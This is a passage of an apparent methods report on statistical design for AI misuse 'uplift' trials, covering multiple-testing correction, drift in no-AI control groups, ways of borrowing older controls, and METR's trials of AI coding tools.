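The argument against correcting for multiple tests is that each model is a separate question, so a finding about one company's model should not need stronger evidence just because the institute has also tested nine others. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians disagree about correction when the treatments are distinct. False alarms also matter less if most models do give uplift. If eight of ten do, uncorrected tests with 80% power would produce an average of 6.4 true findings and 0.1 false ones.

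For misuse studies, the best default seems to be no correction, with a repeat test in new participants when a positive finding would lead to burdensome restrictions. None of the methods above limits misses, but larger groups do. Doubling each group to about 127 people cuts the chance of missing at least one of ten real uplifts from 89% to 20%. The institute should also publish every estimate with its interval. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further, arguing against reducing a study to a single yes-or-no test and favoring measurements at several points in the task and a record of how people used the AI.

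Correcting for multiple tests is much more valuable for verdicts of "no meaningful uplift". The null hypothesis for these verdicts is that the model is dangerous, so a false positive wrongly clears a dangerous model. If ten models each give an uplift right at the limit of what matters, and each has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. A Bonferroni correction would bring this below 2.5%, but would raise the number of people needed per group from about 252 to about 426. A developer that wants to remove safeguards because of such a verdict could reasonably pay for the extra participants.

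## What changes in a no-AI control group over time

A platform that runs for years collects hundreds of control participants, but those recruited this year may not perform like those recruited two years ago, even on the same task under the same rules. Bofill Roig and colleagues call this gap between past and current control results "drift". It can make comparing each new model with all of the controls misleading.

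Comparing a new model with older controls overstates its uplift if controls have since improved, as in the earlier example with model C, and understates it if they have become worse.

### COVID-19 patients within one year

Mortality in RECOVERY's control group fell sharply within months. Between March and June 2020, while the dexamethasone arm was open, 25.7% of patients on usual care died within 28 days. Between November 2020 and March 2021, when the trial compared aspirin with usual care, about 17% did.

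Aspirin made no significant difference, because about 17% of patients died whether or not they took it. If the investigators had compared the patients who took aspirin with the controls from the spring, aspirin would have appeared to prevent about nine deaths per 100 patients, three times the real benefit of dexamethasone.

Part of the fall came from a change in standard care. Fewer than one in ten of the spring controls received dexamethasone, but after RECOVERY showed that it worked, doctors gave steroids to nearly everyone in the aspirin comparison. The drug's average benefit of three points is too small to explain the whole fall. The patients in the aspirin comparison were also younger, with an average age of 59 rather than the 66 of the dexamethasone comparison, partly because the investigators left out people who already took aspirin. The two causes are hard to separate afterwards,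 and an uplift platform would have the same difficulty with its own controls.

### Search engines, web pages and hidden AI use

Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, so a control participant can get an AI's answer without looking for one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two estimates from July of the share of searches with these summaries, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from another company. Similarweb had earlier measured about 15%. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Google's chat-style search, AI Mode, accounted for another 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data.

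These averages may understate how often controls see AI summaries, because people working on a task often phrase their searches as questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Google showed a summary for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google says it withholds summaries on dangerous topics, but it has not published its criteria. Controls in a misuse study may therefore see fewer summaries, though this could change if Google changes its rules.

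It is less clear how much the summaries help. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims they checked. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026), 30 people used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. They tended to find the summaries useful, but the differences were not statistically significant. The summaries most likely improve control scores modestly, so comparing a new model with older controls would overstate its uplift. The institute could measure this effect directly by switching the summaries off for a random half of its controls.

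Blocking AI summaries does not remove AI-written text from the web pages that controls read. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, so controls' exposure depends on which sites they visit. For *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. For about two-thirds of the questions, the top 20 results included at least one site written mostly by AI.

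Such pages could help controls by explaining obscure subjects clearly, or hurt them by repeating errors, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The institute could save the pages that controls visit and track how many a detector flags. To find out whether the pages affect the controls' performance, it would also need some controls to work from a fixed set of saved pages.

Control participants may also use AI secretly, which is called contamination. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where controls probably can't get the drug. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI and 45% with it, and a fifth of controls secretly use the model. The control group's success rate rises to 33%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12. The institute would need about 56% more people to keep the same statistical power.

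The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on the site. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the 712,930 submissions. The rate showed no trend over more than three years.

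Researchers running an uplift study should expect a rate higher than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, but they looked only at submissions that took two hours or less. They also could not see the other AI services that most of these people used. However, the 1% includes studies that may have allowed AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) measured how long students spent on math problems before and after ChatGPT's release. When students were unsupervised, their time on word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, fell by about 1.1% a quarter relative to problems based on graphs. There was no such trend when students were supervised. An uplift platform could run a similar check by supervising a random subset of its controls and comparing their scores with those of the other controls.

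Growing contamination is the main exception to the rule that current controls are the right comparison. Older controls may then be better, because their results are closer to what people can do without AI, while current controls make the model look less useful than it is.

### The people who take part

People are getting better at using AI, which could raise the scores of participants who have a model without affecting controls. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models working alone, so users have room to improve. But there is little direct evidence that practice helps. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed on the one task where this could be tested. The benefit of AI also did not clearly depend on earlier experience with it.

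To detect growing skill at using AI, the institute could keep an older model unchanged in the trial as a reference. If people do better with it each year while the control group's results stay the same, users have probably become better at using AI. Paskov and colleagues' experts also suggested testing participants' AI skills at entry and randomizing within each skill level.

Familiarity with AI might also affect controls. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be slow or unmotivated without one, which would lower control scores and make older controls understate the uplift. This is speculative, but if the institute asked participants about their daily AI use at entry, it could compare heavy and light users in the control group.

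Controls also bring skills they learned from AI before the study. A person who spent last year fixing spreadsheets with a chatbot's help may now be able to fix them alone, even if the study blocks access to AI. Earlier AI use could also have weakened participants' skills, since *Faster Completion, Less Learning* concludes that AI reduced how much students learned from their math problems. A short test of basic skills, taken without AI and kept the same every year, would show whether new participants start out stronger or weaker than earlier ones.

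The mix of volunteers can change too. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates who were free for eight weeks in summer, and a platform that recruited in winter would attract different people. The mix can affect results, because controls with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at one of the core tasks. Later groups will also lack people who refuse to work without AI.

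A new recruitment source can make a much larger difference. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. An uplift platform should record where each participant came from and who declined to take part. Before switching to a new recruitment source, it should use the old and new sources together for a period.

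### The tasks, staff and grading

A task becomes easier once its answer is public. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two of the test sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data for one set early and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. If a platform reuses its tasks for years, past participants could also share solutions.

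Leaked tasks raise control scores, so comparisons with older controls overstate uplift. Leaks can raise the scores of people with AI even more if a newer model's training data included the answers. The institute could periodically introduce new tasks of similar difficulty. If people do much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. The institute could also check whether the model solves the old tasks unusually well on its own.

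Higher pay may make people try harder, which would raise scores in every arm and again make older controls overstate uplift. It could also tempt controls to cheat by using AI, since pay and AI use are linked on Prolific. When the institute has to raise its rates, it could randomly assign participants to the old or new rate for a few weeks and compare the results.

With practice, staff learn which instructions confuse people and how to keep equipment working, so later participants may lose less time and score higher. The institute should keep dated copies of its instructions and log every question that staff answer. If it rewrites the instructions, it could give some new participants the old version to measure the effect of the change.

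Success criteria can also change. Hong and colleagues loosened the rule for moving on from their first task on the second day because few people were passing. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which arm, they cut one pass mark to a fifth of its original level. Neither change biased their comparison, because everyone started together and the same final rules applied to both arms. In a platform trial, controls from before and after such a change would not be comparable unless the institute rescored the older ones.

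Even with fixed criteria, graders may become stricter or more lenient over time. They can also disagree with each other about the same work. Xu and Malkin measured agreement of only 0.47 between two researchers who rated survey answers for level of detail, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automated grading can also change, because a developer can update or retire the grading model. If grading becomes more lenient, current participants get higher scores for the same work, and comparing them with older controls overstates uplift.

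### Changes that affect everyone and changes that affect only some arms

Some causes of drift change every arm by about the same amount, while others mainly affect either controls or people with AI. The table gives the most likely pattern for each cause.

| Change over time | Controls' scores | Scores with AI | Uplift measured against older controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI answers in search | Probably rise | Little change | Probably too high |
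| More AI-written web pages | Unclear | Unclear, probably a smaller effect | Unclear |
| More hidden AI use | Rise | No change | Closer to the true uplift over no AI |
| Growing skill with AI | No change | Rise | Correct for current users |
| More dependence on AI | Fall | No change | Too low |
| Skills learned earlier from AI | Rise or fall | Rise or fall, perhaps less | Too high or too low |
| Different volunteers | Rise or fall | Similar change | Too high or too low |
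| Leaked tasks | Rise | Rise, perhaps more | Too high |
| Higher pay | Rise | Rise | Too high |
| Better-trained staff | Rise | Rise | Too high |
| More lenient grading | Rise | Rise | Too high |

If a change affects all arms equally, a given model's uplift stays the same, and researchers can measure the size of the change in any arm that stays open. But a change that affects only people with AI alters the model's uplift, and an AI arm then gives no information about what has happened to controls.

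These two situations can look identical if the institute stops recruiting controls. Suppose it tests model A in January and both A and C in July.

| | Controls, January | Model A, January | Model A, July | Model C, July | Controls, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| Only AI users improve | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 30% |

The two cases differ only in the last column. If everyone has improved, model C's uplift is 20 points, and using the January controls overstates it as 25. If only AI users have improved, 25 points is correct. In that case, an analyst who saw model A's scores rise by 5 points and assumed that controls had improved equally would wrongly reduce the estimate to 20. For a dangerous task, that mistake would make the model look safer than it is.

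Growing skill can also distort comparisons between models. In the second row, model C's uplift in July is 10 points higher than model A's was in January, but only 5 points higher than model A's in July. The other 5 points come from people getting better at using AI.

### Safeguards and their limits

The strictest way to prevent contamination is to control which devices people use. Participants in the laboratory trial could use only the study's laptops and phones during sessions, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and AI tools. Even so, 4 of the 76 controls later admitted occasionally using AI to help with the study. A firewall blocks only the AI tools its operators know about, so someone has to keep the list current. Otherwise, controls can gain access to newer tools, which is another source of drift.

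Other methods depend more on participants' cooperation. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI Overviews. They logged all AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff who worked in person and were paid by the hour, with no reward for high scores.

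AI use is harder to prevent in remote studies. The negotiation experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) blocked copying and pasting on its task screens and ended the session after three attempts to take a screenshot. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a study that required participants to record their screens. None of these measures would stop someone from using a phone to photograph the screen and ask a chatbot.

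Restrictions can also lower the quality of the work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% of the responses were very short or irrelevant, though the two groups may overlap. Lazy or careless control participants would make a model look more useful than it is.

With amnesty questions, researchers ask participants after the study whether they broke the rules and promise not to penalize them for admitting it. These questions are easy to add, but people may still lie. Xu and Malkin told participants that their answer would not affect their pay, and nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, although the researchers suspected 8% of those who took the basic survey of doing so. Those suspicions could also be wrong, because they were based mainly on copying and pasting. *Recognising,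 Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that detection software, behavioral signs and self-reports give different estimates.

A list experiment offers more privacy. Some participants see a list of harmless statements, others see the same list with "I have used AI" added, and everyone reports only how many are true. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who have used AI, without revealing who they are. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI on a study, this method gave 14% and a direct question gave 11%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The method needs a large sample, and the institute can't use it to find out whose results to check.

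Removing controls who admit to using AI can create a new bias. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, the controls who remain will be unusually able, and the model will look less useful than it is. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis, then repeat it without those who admitted using AI. When Hong and colleagues excluded four such controls, their conclusions did not change.

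The institute could measure drift from all causes together by giving new controls the same set of tasks in every period. A change in their scores would reveal drift but not its cause. The tasks might leak, so the institute should keep some secret and use them sparingly.

Sample size is the greater limitation. In the earlier timeline with three models, 25% of the 60 controls from the first half of the year succeeded, compared with 35% of the 60 from the second half. If those were the true rates, a test comparing the two groups would detect the 10-point drift only about 22% of the time. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power would take almost 1,400 controls in each period. A finding of "no significant drift" from a platform of ordinary size is therefore poor evidence that the older controls are safe to use.

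Drift in grading is much easier to measure, because the same work can be graded twice. The institute can mix old work with new, remove names and dates, and give everything to the current graders. If they pass 36% of the old work and the original graders passed 30%, grading has become more lenient by 6 percentage points. Using the new grades for both periods removes most of that drift. If the institute uses an automated grader, it can rescore the whole archive whenever the grader's model changes.

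The institute can regrade only work that it can store, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A laboratory sample may spoil, leaving only the original measurements. Graders may also recognize old work from the software or events it mentions and grade it differently.

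## Using control results from before a model entered

A platform that has run for two years may have results from hundreds of control participants, while the arm for a new model has only a few dozen concurrent controls. The institute has already paid for the older results, and adding them makes the new model's estimate more precise. In the earlier design with 63 people per group, adding 189 older controls would raise the power from 80% to 94% if nothing had changed since they took part. Alternatively, the institute could keep 80% power, recruit only 37 people per group, and finish the arm sooner.

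This gain is limited because older controls don't reduce the chance error in the model's own arm. If the two groups start out equal in size, even an unlimited number of older controls could only halve the variance of the uplift estimate. Older controls also add bias if control results have drifted.

### The bias from simple pooling

The simplest method is to treat all controls as one group. Suppose older controls make up a share w of that group and averaged C₁, while concurrent controls average C₂. The pooled average is

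w × C₁ + (1 − w) × C₂ = C₂ − w × (C₂ − C₁).

The institute subtracts this average from the new model's score, so the estimated uplift is too high by

w × (C₂ − C₁),

which is the share of older controls times the drift. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias. As long as the share of older controls stays the same, a larger trial gives a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong answer.

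The simulations in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* match this formula. In the worst case, three-quarters of the controls predated the new arm, and results jumped by 0.08 standard deviations when it opened. The bias was 0.06 standard deviations, or 40% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. A gradual rise of the same total size caused half as much bias.

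The same invented trial of two models illustrates all the methods that follow. Each group has 100 people in each period, and model B enters at the start of period 2. The figures are the true success rates.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 20% | 35% |
| Model A | 30% | 65% |
| Model B | – | 75% |

Model B has an uplift of 40 points over its concurrent controls. Including the older controls lowers the control rate to 27.5% and raises the uplift to 47.5 points. The bias is 7.5 points, half of the 15-point drift, because half of the pooled controls are older.

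A biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average if it is much less noisy. With 100 people per group, pooling earlier and concurrent controls would be more accurate on average than using only concurrent controls if the drift were below about 7 points. With 400 per group, the drift would have to be below about 3.5 points, because a larger trial has less noise to remove. Trials of this size usually miss such small changes, so it is hard to know whether the drift is small enough.

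That difficulty undermines test-then-pool, in which researchers first test whether older and concurrent controls differ and pool them only if they find no significant difference. In the example, the test would detect the 15-point drift about two-thirds of the time. In the other third of trials, the institute would pool the controls, and the estimate would still have roughly the full bias on average.

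### Correcting for drift with another model's arm

Model A was open in both periods, so its results may help to show how conditions changed. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, studied a regression that uses them. It divides the trial into periods, with a new one starting whenever an arm enters or leaves, and models each participant's expected result as

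control level in period 1 + effect of the arm + effect of the period.

Statisticians call this a step-function regression because the period effect jumps at each boundary. It applies the same period effect to every arm. For the trial with models A and B, the regression estimates the control rate in period 2 as

(1 − ρ) × C₂ + ρ × [C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)],

where A₁ and A₂ are model A's results in the two periods. The part in square brackets is the old control rate, updated by the change among A's users. Its weight, ρ, depends on the numbers of controls (c₁ and c₂) and of A's users (a₁ and a₂) in each period:

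ρ = (1/c₂) / (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/a₁ + 1/a₂).

When all the groups are equal, ρ is one quarter. The estimated control rate is therefore

¾ × 35 + ¼ × (20 + 65 − 30) = 40%,

and model B's uplift comes out as 35 points instead of 40. The regression has replaced an estimate that was 7.5 points too high with one that is 5 points too low.

The error arises because the two groups did not improve equally. Controls gained 15 points between the periods, while A's users gained 35, perhaps because A's users had learned to use the model better. Updating the old control rate by 35 points gives 55%, which is 20 points too high, and a quarter of that excess is carried into model B's estimate. If better search results had helped the controls while A's users stayed at 30%, the error would have gone the other way, and the regression would have put B's uplift at almost 44 points.

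The benefit is small for this risk. The regression reduces the variance of the control estimate by 25%. Model B's arm is as noisy as before, so if results vary equally in all groups, the variance of the uplift falls by only 12.5%. The 95% confidence interval shrinks from about 13 points on either side to about 12. If equal numbers are always assigned to the control group and model A, the variance of the control estimate can never fall by more than half, however many older controls there are.

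Researchers can remove the error by estimating a separate trend for A's users. The estimate then returns to 40 points, but the older controls no longer contribute to it, so the whole gain in precision comes from assuming that A's users and the controls drift equally. The data are a weak check on that assumption. With 100 people per group, a test would detect the 20-point difference between the two trends only about 60% of the time, and a 10-point difference about 20% of the time.

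Bofill Roig and colleagues argue that in small trials the precision gained can outweigh the bias. In the example, the regression would be more accurate on average than concurrent controls alone if the two trends differed by less than about 10 points.

### Other methods on the same numbers

The next table applies the main alternatives to the same trial.

| Method | Uplift of model B | Main assumption |
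|---|---|---|
| Concurrent controls only | 40 points | None beyond proper randomization |
| Simple pooling | 47.5 points | Control results have not drifted |
| Older controls at half weight | 45 points | Any drift is small |
| Step-function regression | 35 points | Every arm drifts by the same number of points |
| Logistic step-function regression | 36.5 points | The odds of success change by the same factor in every arm |
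| Bayesian time machine | 35 to 47.5 points | Every arm drifts equally and smoothly |
| Network method | 35 points | Model A's uplift stays constant |
| Doubly robust estimator | 40 points | Little beyond proper randomization |

**Logistic regression** is the usual choice when each participant either succeeds or fails. It models the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. Trends that are equal in percentage points are usually unequal in odds. If controls rise from 20% to 35%, an equal rise in points would take A's users from 30% to 45%, while multiplying their odds by the same factor as the controls' would take them to 48%. An analyst therefore has to decide both whether the arms drift equally and on which scale, and a platform of ordinary size doesn't have enough data to distinguish 45% from 48%.

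**The Bayesian time machine** divides the trial into equal calendar periods, called buckets, numbered backwards from the most recent. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka et al., 2024) adapts the method from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical scores. Like the step-function regression, it uses the same time effect for all arms within each period. It also smooths these effects, so that each bucket continues the trend of its neighbours unless there is strong evidence against it. Before the trial, researchers choose a prior that determines the strength of the smoothing.

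The estimate depends a good deal on the prior. In a simple version with one bucket per period, a prior that allows almost no change between buckets gives nearly the same estimate as pooling (47.5 points), and one that allows large changes gives nearly the same estimate as the regression (35 points). Some prior in between would give the correct 40 points, but only because two errors happened to cancel.

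**Priors that discount old data** give the older controls less weight than the concurrent ones. In the simplest kind, a power prior, researchers choose the weight. At half weight, the 100 older controls in the example count as 50 people, or a third of the total, so the bias is a third of the 15-point drift. Other versions set the weight by how well the older and concurrent results agree. Small groups can agree by chance, so this only partly protects against bias from drift.

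A more elaborate version, the meta-analytic-predictive prior, treats each earlier period as a separate study and estimates how much control results vary between periods. The more they vary, the less weight the older controls get. This method doesn't use data from other models' arms, so the progress of A's users can't bias it. However, it assumes that differences between periods are random, regardless of the periods' order. That assumption fails if controls improve steadily because search engines are getting better.

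**Network methods** come from meta-analysis, where researchers often compare two drugs through a third. Comparing model B directly with controls in period 2 gives a difference of 40 points. The indirect comparison goes through model A. B was 10 points better than A in period 2, and A was 10 points better than controls in period 1, so B should be 20 points better than controls. The most precise combined estimate gives the direct comparison three-quarters of the weight and the indirect one a quarter, which again comes to 35 points. The network method relies on the same assumption as the regression, but it makes a violation easier to see because it produces two estimates of the same quantity. When those estimates are as different as 40 and 20 points, an analyst should investigate why before averaging them.

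**Doubly robust estimators** combine two models. One predicts a participant's result from their entry date and personal traits, and the other gives their probability of being assigned to each arm. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is correct. Investigators in a randomized trial know the assignment probabilities, so they can rely on the second model even if the first is wrong.

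*Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues, 2024) applies these estimators to the average effect among people who joined while the arm was open. It proves that older controls add no precision in large samples when the date of entry alone determines whether an arm is open. They can add precision when availability also depends on chance, for example if random server failures make model B unavailable to some people who join on a given day, but researchers must then model that availability correctly.

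In the simulations, an ordinary regression on older and concurrent data gained precision. Using only concurrent controls made the variance 1.2 to 1.5 times as large. But unlike the doubly robust estimator, the regression became biased when its model of the outcome was wrong.

Santacatterina and colleagues conclude that recording traits that predict results is more important than using older controls. This is good advice for uplift studies, where participants can take a short skills test before they start. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with scores on the main task, adjusting for them cuts the variance of the uplift estimate by about 25%. That is twice the gain from older controls in the worked example, and it requires no assumption about drift. A correlation of 0.35 would match the gain from the regression.

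### Power and false alarms in simulations

In 2022 simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, the step-function regression kept false alarms at the intended 2.5% and had more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone, provided every arm drifted equally. This held whether results jumped, rose gradually, or rose and then fell. For numerical scores, the regression also required randomization in small blocks, so that each arm received its share of participants throughout the trial.

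The method did much worse when the trends differed. If the controls improved more than A's users, the false-alarm rate could double to over 5%. It passed 10% in one set of simulations where outcomes were yes-or-no and treatment A was harmful. If A's users improved more than the controls, false alarms fell below 1%, but the trial also missed more real effects. This second pattern seems likelier in an uplift trial if users are learning how to get more from AI, and it is the more dangerous one in a misuse study.

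The gain in power is mathematically consistent with an earlier result that seems to contradict it. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* calls the step-function regression equivalent to using concurrent controls, but the two papers differ mainly in what they call concurrent. The earlier paper's "concurrent" method estimated both treatments' effects jointly, so first-period controls still influenced the new treatment's result through the older treatment. That method had up to 15 percentage points more power than a simple test of the new treatment against its concurrent controls.

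Simple pooling met the usual standard, keeping the false-alarm rate at its intended level, only when the drift was below 0.5% of a standard deviation. No uplift platform could verify that its drift was that small. A regression that assumed a straight-line trend worked when the trend was straight but gave biased estimates after a jump.

In 2024 Bofill Roig and colleagues compared the regression, the time machine and the meta-analytic-predictive prior in trials with 250 people per treatment. With equal drift, the regression again kept false alarms under control. The time machine also kept them under control when its prior allowed large changes, but then it had about the same power as the regression. Priors that allowed only small changes gave it more power but also more false alarms. The meta-analytic-predictive prior produced some extra false alarms, but the number stopped growing once the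 drift was large enough for the method to stop using the older controls.

They also simulated a trial with ten treatments, each with its own trend. The trends varied randomly around the control group's, so the differences averaged out and the regression kept its false-alarm rate. But if people are getting better at using AI models in general, every AI arm will drift away from the controls in the same direction, and adding more models won't average that out. In their three-treatment simulations, the error was worse when two earlier treatments shared the same unusual trend than when only one had it.

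*Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) examined how much arms need to overlap. With 250 people per treatment, the regression helped most when a new arm opened after every 175 participants. It didn't help when each arm opened only after the previous one had closed, because no treatment linked one period to the next. The fast platform in the earlier timetable, which recruits for three weeks out of every six, would have the same problem.

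Fitting a spline, a smooth curve, to the drift added about three percentage points of power even without overlap. But splines produced too many false alarms when results jumped suddenly, as they might when a search engine introduces AI summaries or the institute switches to a new recruitment site. Statistical models that treated the periods as random variation controlled false alarms only when there was no drift. A version that let each arm's trend vary randomly reduced the errors caused by unequal trends but did not eliminate them.

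Krotka and colleagues also tried the methods on real data from a trial of a drug for a rare brain disease. They pretended that one dose had joined late and compared how ill patients were before treatment, so the true difference was zero. Patients who joined later tended to be less ill.

| Method | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | −1.70 | 1.77 |
| Concurrent controls only | −0.41 | 2.03 |
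| Step-function regression | −0.01 | 1.90 |

Pooling showed an apparent benefit from the late dose, even though no one had taken it yet. The regression estimate was very close to zero, but with a standard error of 1.90 this was partly luck. The gain in precision is more informative, because the variance was about 13% lower than with concurrent controls alone, almost the same reduction as in the worked example.

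### Early looks at another model

Using older controls can also cause bias even when nothing has drifted. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) studies a trial that holds an interim analysis of treatment A just as treatment B enters. The step-function regression uses the older controls only if A continues after that analysis, because otherwise no treatment arm spans both periods. The early result for A therefore determines whether older controls count toward B's estimate.

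If the institute's rule is to drop model A when its early results look poor, A is more likely to stay in the trial when the period 1 controls happened to do badly, because that makes A look better by comparison. The older controls are then used in B's comparison mostly when their scores are too low, so B's estimated uplift is too high. A rule that closes A early for success has the opposite effect, because the older controls remain in use mostly when they did unusually well.

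The bias is modest. With 150 people per group and a useless model A that has a 50% chance of closing, B's estimated uplift is about 0.02 standard deviations too high whenever A continues, by the paper's formula. The simulated trials were designed to detect an effect of 0.32, which is far larger. The bias is greatest when the interim analysis happens exactly when B enters.

Krotka and colleagues propose a corrected estimate that subtracts the expected bias. The best version kept the false alarm rate close to 2.5% and still had more power than an analysis using only concurrent controls, but the gain was notably smaller than in trials without interim analyses. The correction covers only two treatments, and a platform with many arms would probably need simulations to estimate the bias. An institute can avoid most of the problem by closing arms for reasons unrelated to their results, such as reaching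 a planned size.

### I-SPY 2 and the drug regulators

I-SPY 2 included earlier controls, so it could compare its 69 pembrolizumab patients with 180 controls. If, for example, only 40 of the 180 had been concurrent, using those alone would have nearly doubled the variance of the estimate.

The trial could tolerate some bias in return, because a later trial of the drugs that graduated would probably reveal a mistake caused by drift. An uplift platform could likewise use older controls when a small arm is used only to screen models for further testing, but this would be harder to justify if the final judgment of a model's safety rested on that arm's result.

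Regulators are more cautious about trials that support the approval of a drug. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance keeps older controls out of the main comparison. According to Bofill Roig and colleagues, the FDA's 2023 draft also suggested analyzing results within separate periods to avoid bias from time trends. The step-function regression is one way to do this.

European advice has been less specific. A 2023 review by Bofill Roig and colleagues found that only four of the 37 American, European and international guidelines available in May 2021 dealt with platform trials, and one of those was European. All four warned about drift, but only the FDA's guideline on COVID-19 took a clear position, advising against using older controls. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency recommended simulations for trials that use controls from outside the trial, a related problem.

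The disease-specific guidelines are the most useful for uplift studies. They discourage using past or outside controls when a disease or its standard treatment changes quickly, as both did with COVID-19. The standard treatment in most uplift trials is internet search, which is also changing quickly. However, 12 of the 37 guidelines accepted such controls for rare diseases, which have too few patients for a full control group. The closest equivalent would be a study of scarce specialists, such as experienced virologists, where the institute might recruit only a handful of new controls each year.

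### When older controls are defensible

Most uplift trials should base their sample size and main result on concurrent controls, and report a second analysis that adds older controls. When the institute relies on older controls, several conditions make the result easier to defend.

Any earlier control results used should be recent. Suppose controls improve by one point a month and a new arm recruits for two months. Controls from the three months before it opened are on average 2.5 months older than those recruited alongside it. If they make up half of the control group, pooling causes a bias of 1.25 points. If the institute instead drew the same number evenly from the previous two years, the bias would be 6.5 points.

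The tasks, recruitment sources and rules for controls should also have stayed the same, and current graders should have rescored the older work. Bofill Roig and colleagues would allow simple pooling only in a stable environment, such as a short trial with an objective outcome and similar participants throughout. Otherwise they recommend the step-function regression. In uplift trials, this regression requires a model that stayed open and unchanged across both periods, and good reason to believe that results for its users and for the controls drifted equally. Changes in staff or pay might affect both groups equally, but better search engines and growing skill with AI would not.

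Drift matters less when the uplift is large. If half of the controls are older, drift would have to be twice the estimated uplift to explain all of it. A pooled estimate of 47.5 points would require a drift of 95 points, which is hardly possible, whereas an estimate of 5 points would require only 10. Older controls can therefore help confirm that a model gives substantial uplift, even if they make the estimate of its size less accurate.

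Before it sees any results for the new model, the institute should choose the method, the weight of the older controls and the earliest date from which it will accept controls. In the worked example, defensible-sounding methods gave answers from 35 to 47.5 points, so a developer or a critic choosing afterwards could pick a convenient one. The institute should also publish how the answer changes under different assumptions. This is simple arithmetic for the step-function regression with equal groups. If the trends of A's users and the controls might differ by up to 10 points in either direction, that difference alone could make the estimate wrong by up to 2.5 points.

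Older controls are hardest to justify when the institute wants to conclude that a model gives no meaningful uplift. If model B's true uplift in the example were 5 points, the regression would estimate it as zero, and the narrower confidence interval would make that wrong estimate look more precise.

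## Replacing the no-AI comparison when it no longer works

All these ways of using older controls assume that a platform can still recruit some new ones. That is becoming difficult in software development. During the second of METR's two trials of AI coding tools, a growing share of programmers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, in which 16 programmers, paid $150 an hour, completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks averaged two hours each and came from software projects the programmers had worked on for five years on average. The programmers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a computer then decided at random whether they could use AI for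 it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The raw difference was 34%, but by chance the AI tasks were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the programmers' own estimates. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

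Of 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five, including the programmers' close knowledge of their projects and the AI's unreliability. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 screen recordings. The result may not hold for less experienced programmers or for smaller, newer projects.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, together supplying more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

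| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
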